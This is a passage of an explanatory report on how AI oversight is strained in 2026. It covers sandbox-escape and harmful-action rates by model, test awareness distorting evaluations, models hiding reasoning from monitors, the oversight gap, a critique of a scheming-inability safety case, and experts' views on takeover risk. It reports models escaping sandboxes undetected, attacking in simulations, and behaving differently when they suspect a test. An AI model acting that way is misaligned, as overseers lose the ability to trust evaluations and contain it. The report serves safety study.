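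| Model | Went outside the weakened sandbox | Severely harmful action in the simulated incident | Audits where test awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | About 80% | – |
| Opus 5 | – | About 30% | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | About 30% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | – | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | – | 43% |

AISI found an even higher rate in one of its pre-release tests, where Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) introduces the research, and a Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports the figure.

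Test behaviour is a proxy for behaviour in use, and a model that recognises tests can make it a poor one. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 50% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the testers will see

$$0.96 \times 1\% + 0.04 \times 50\% \approx 3\%$$

If the same model suspects a test in only 10% of runs in ordinary use, it will break the rules in about 45% of all those runs. Testers could not distinguish it from a second model that breaks the rules 3% of the time whether or not it suspects a test, because both would get the same test result. If both models suspected a test in only 30% of test runs, the testers would see the first break the rules in about 35% of runs and the second in 3%.

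These rates are invented, and the real figures of 96% and 3.1% come from different tests. A model can also consider that a situation might be a test without concluding that it is one. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves much worse when it suspects nothing, and cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A model may behave better than usual if it suspects a test of its conduct, but worse if it suspects a harmless simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues never saw Opus 5.5 attack in the experiment with edited summaries, and they think one reason may be that it more often reasoned that somebody might be testing its alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, out of that experiment because it recognised simulations too often for the results to mean much. Mythos 5, however, used the idea that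 its surroundings were simulated as a reason to continue attacking.

Earlier tests have been poor guides to how models behave. Anthropic says its pre-release checks did not reveal misconduct as severe as Mythos 5's. In April, AISI found that Opus 4.7 did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but could not rule out that awareness of the test had changed the model's behavior. Opus 4.7 also attacked a real company in four of Anthropic's test runs. These are different kinds of misconduct, so AISI's finding was not necessarily wrong, but it covered less than a reader might have assumed.

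Nor has every developer's record improved. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Models also seem to be getting better at escaping when they try. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

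In testing, Mythos 5.2 was less inclined than Mythos 5 to leave a sandbox, but more able than earlier models to do so undetected. If both results hold in ordinary use, containment depends more than before on the model's willingness to stay within bounds. This willingness also becomes harder to measure as models learn to recognise tests.

### What overseers can see

Many monitors rely on a model's written reasoning, and models can now do more without writing it down. Without showing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in AISI's tests managed problems of about six minutes. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they were aware of a monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings,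 concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

Monitors that inspect a model's internal activity could fill some of the gap. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from completely explaining how models work inside to tools that can help with safety within about 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, but the team has had more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, which might reveal a plan or suspicion that the model never writes down. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

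Better tools help only if somebody uses them on enough of the work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, consider what happens to oversight as AI systems take over AI research itself. They define *oversight demand* as the amount of oversight the work needs and *oversight capacity* as the ability to provide it, which includes expertise, staff and monitoring tools. An organisation may not use all its capacity, so the gap depends on what it actually does:

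$$\text{oversight gap} = \text{oversight demand} - \text{oversight achieved}$$

Suppose a laboratory's staff make 100 changes to its code each day, and colleagues review them all, as they need to. AI agents then raise output to 1,000 changes a day, and better tools let the reviewers handle 300. Review capacity has tripled, but 700 changes a day that need review now go without it, up from zero. This gap would shrink if the agents made so few errors that most changes no longer needed review. It would widen if the reviewers spent their time on new projects instead, or lost their detailed knowledge of the code because they had stopped writing it.

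Chan and colleagues list ways AI agents could make oversight easier and ways they could make it harder, but don't predict the net effect. The agents leave extensive records, and a company can monitor them continuously in ways that would be unacceptable for human staff. But the agents work faster than people, and their results may be harder to understand. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to track, for example, how staff divide their time and how many AI errors get past review.

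The 2026 incidents illustrate the difference between having the capacity for oversight and exercising it. Anthropic had records of its tests but did not examine them closely enough until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to. Its later search also shows how AI can add capacity. At five minutes each, reviewing the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would take a person more than 380 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had Claude do it. But a Claude model that reviews other Claude models may share their blind spots.

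Some developers argue that their existing oversight is enough for now. Google DeepMind made a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. One premise was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do. DeepMind reasoned that an AI system under comparable oversight would need the same skill, and the company's tests suggested that the model lacked it.

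*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes this premise. The reviewers found no worked examples or data behind it, call it "an intuitive analogy", and offer counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Access to an important system and controls that failed to catch a mistake were enough to cause both incidents, without anyone having to hide anything.

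Both examples were accidents, while the safety case was about an AI system that deliberately works against its developer. DeepMind could reply that ordinary oversight is better at stopping deliberate sabotage than honest mistakes, but it would need evidence. The examples show that an agent can cause severe harm without out-planning its overseers, and the cybersecurity incidents also suggest this. The reviewers add that such a safety case can expire, because it relies on AI systems lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are working to improve. They think it should state which observations would invalidate it.

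### Expert opinion

In November 2026, Christiano, who had warned in 2019 that people would lose control to systems pursuing measurable goals, said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that AI far more capable than people is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Forbes Australia reported both views that month in *'Sock puppets'*.

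These are judgements, not measurements, and Christiano held a version of this view long before the recent incidents. The incidents are some evidence for his account of the mechanism, since the models pursued their assigned tasks recklessly. They are weaker evidence for the prediction of a takeover, because Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that a model had goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight.

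Other researchers expect the capability gap to open more slowly. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gives about a 20% chance that AI will rapidly improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for the full automation of work is 2040, according to Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). This disagreement is about when such systems will arrive, not whether overseers could control them. In July, Anthropic said it was cautiously optimistic that tighter monitoring and further alignment work could overcome the kind of risk its incidents had exposed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion. By September, it was also calling for coordinated pacing of AI development so that safety research can keep up.
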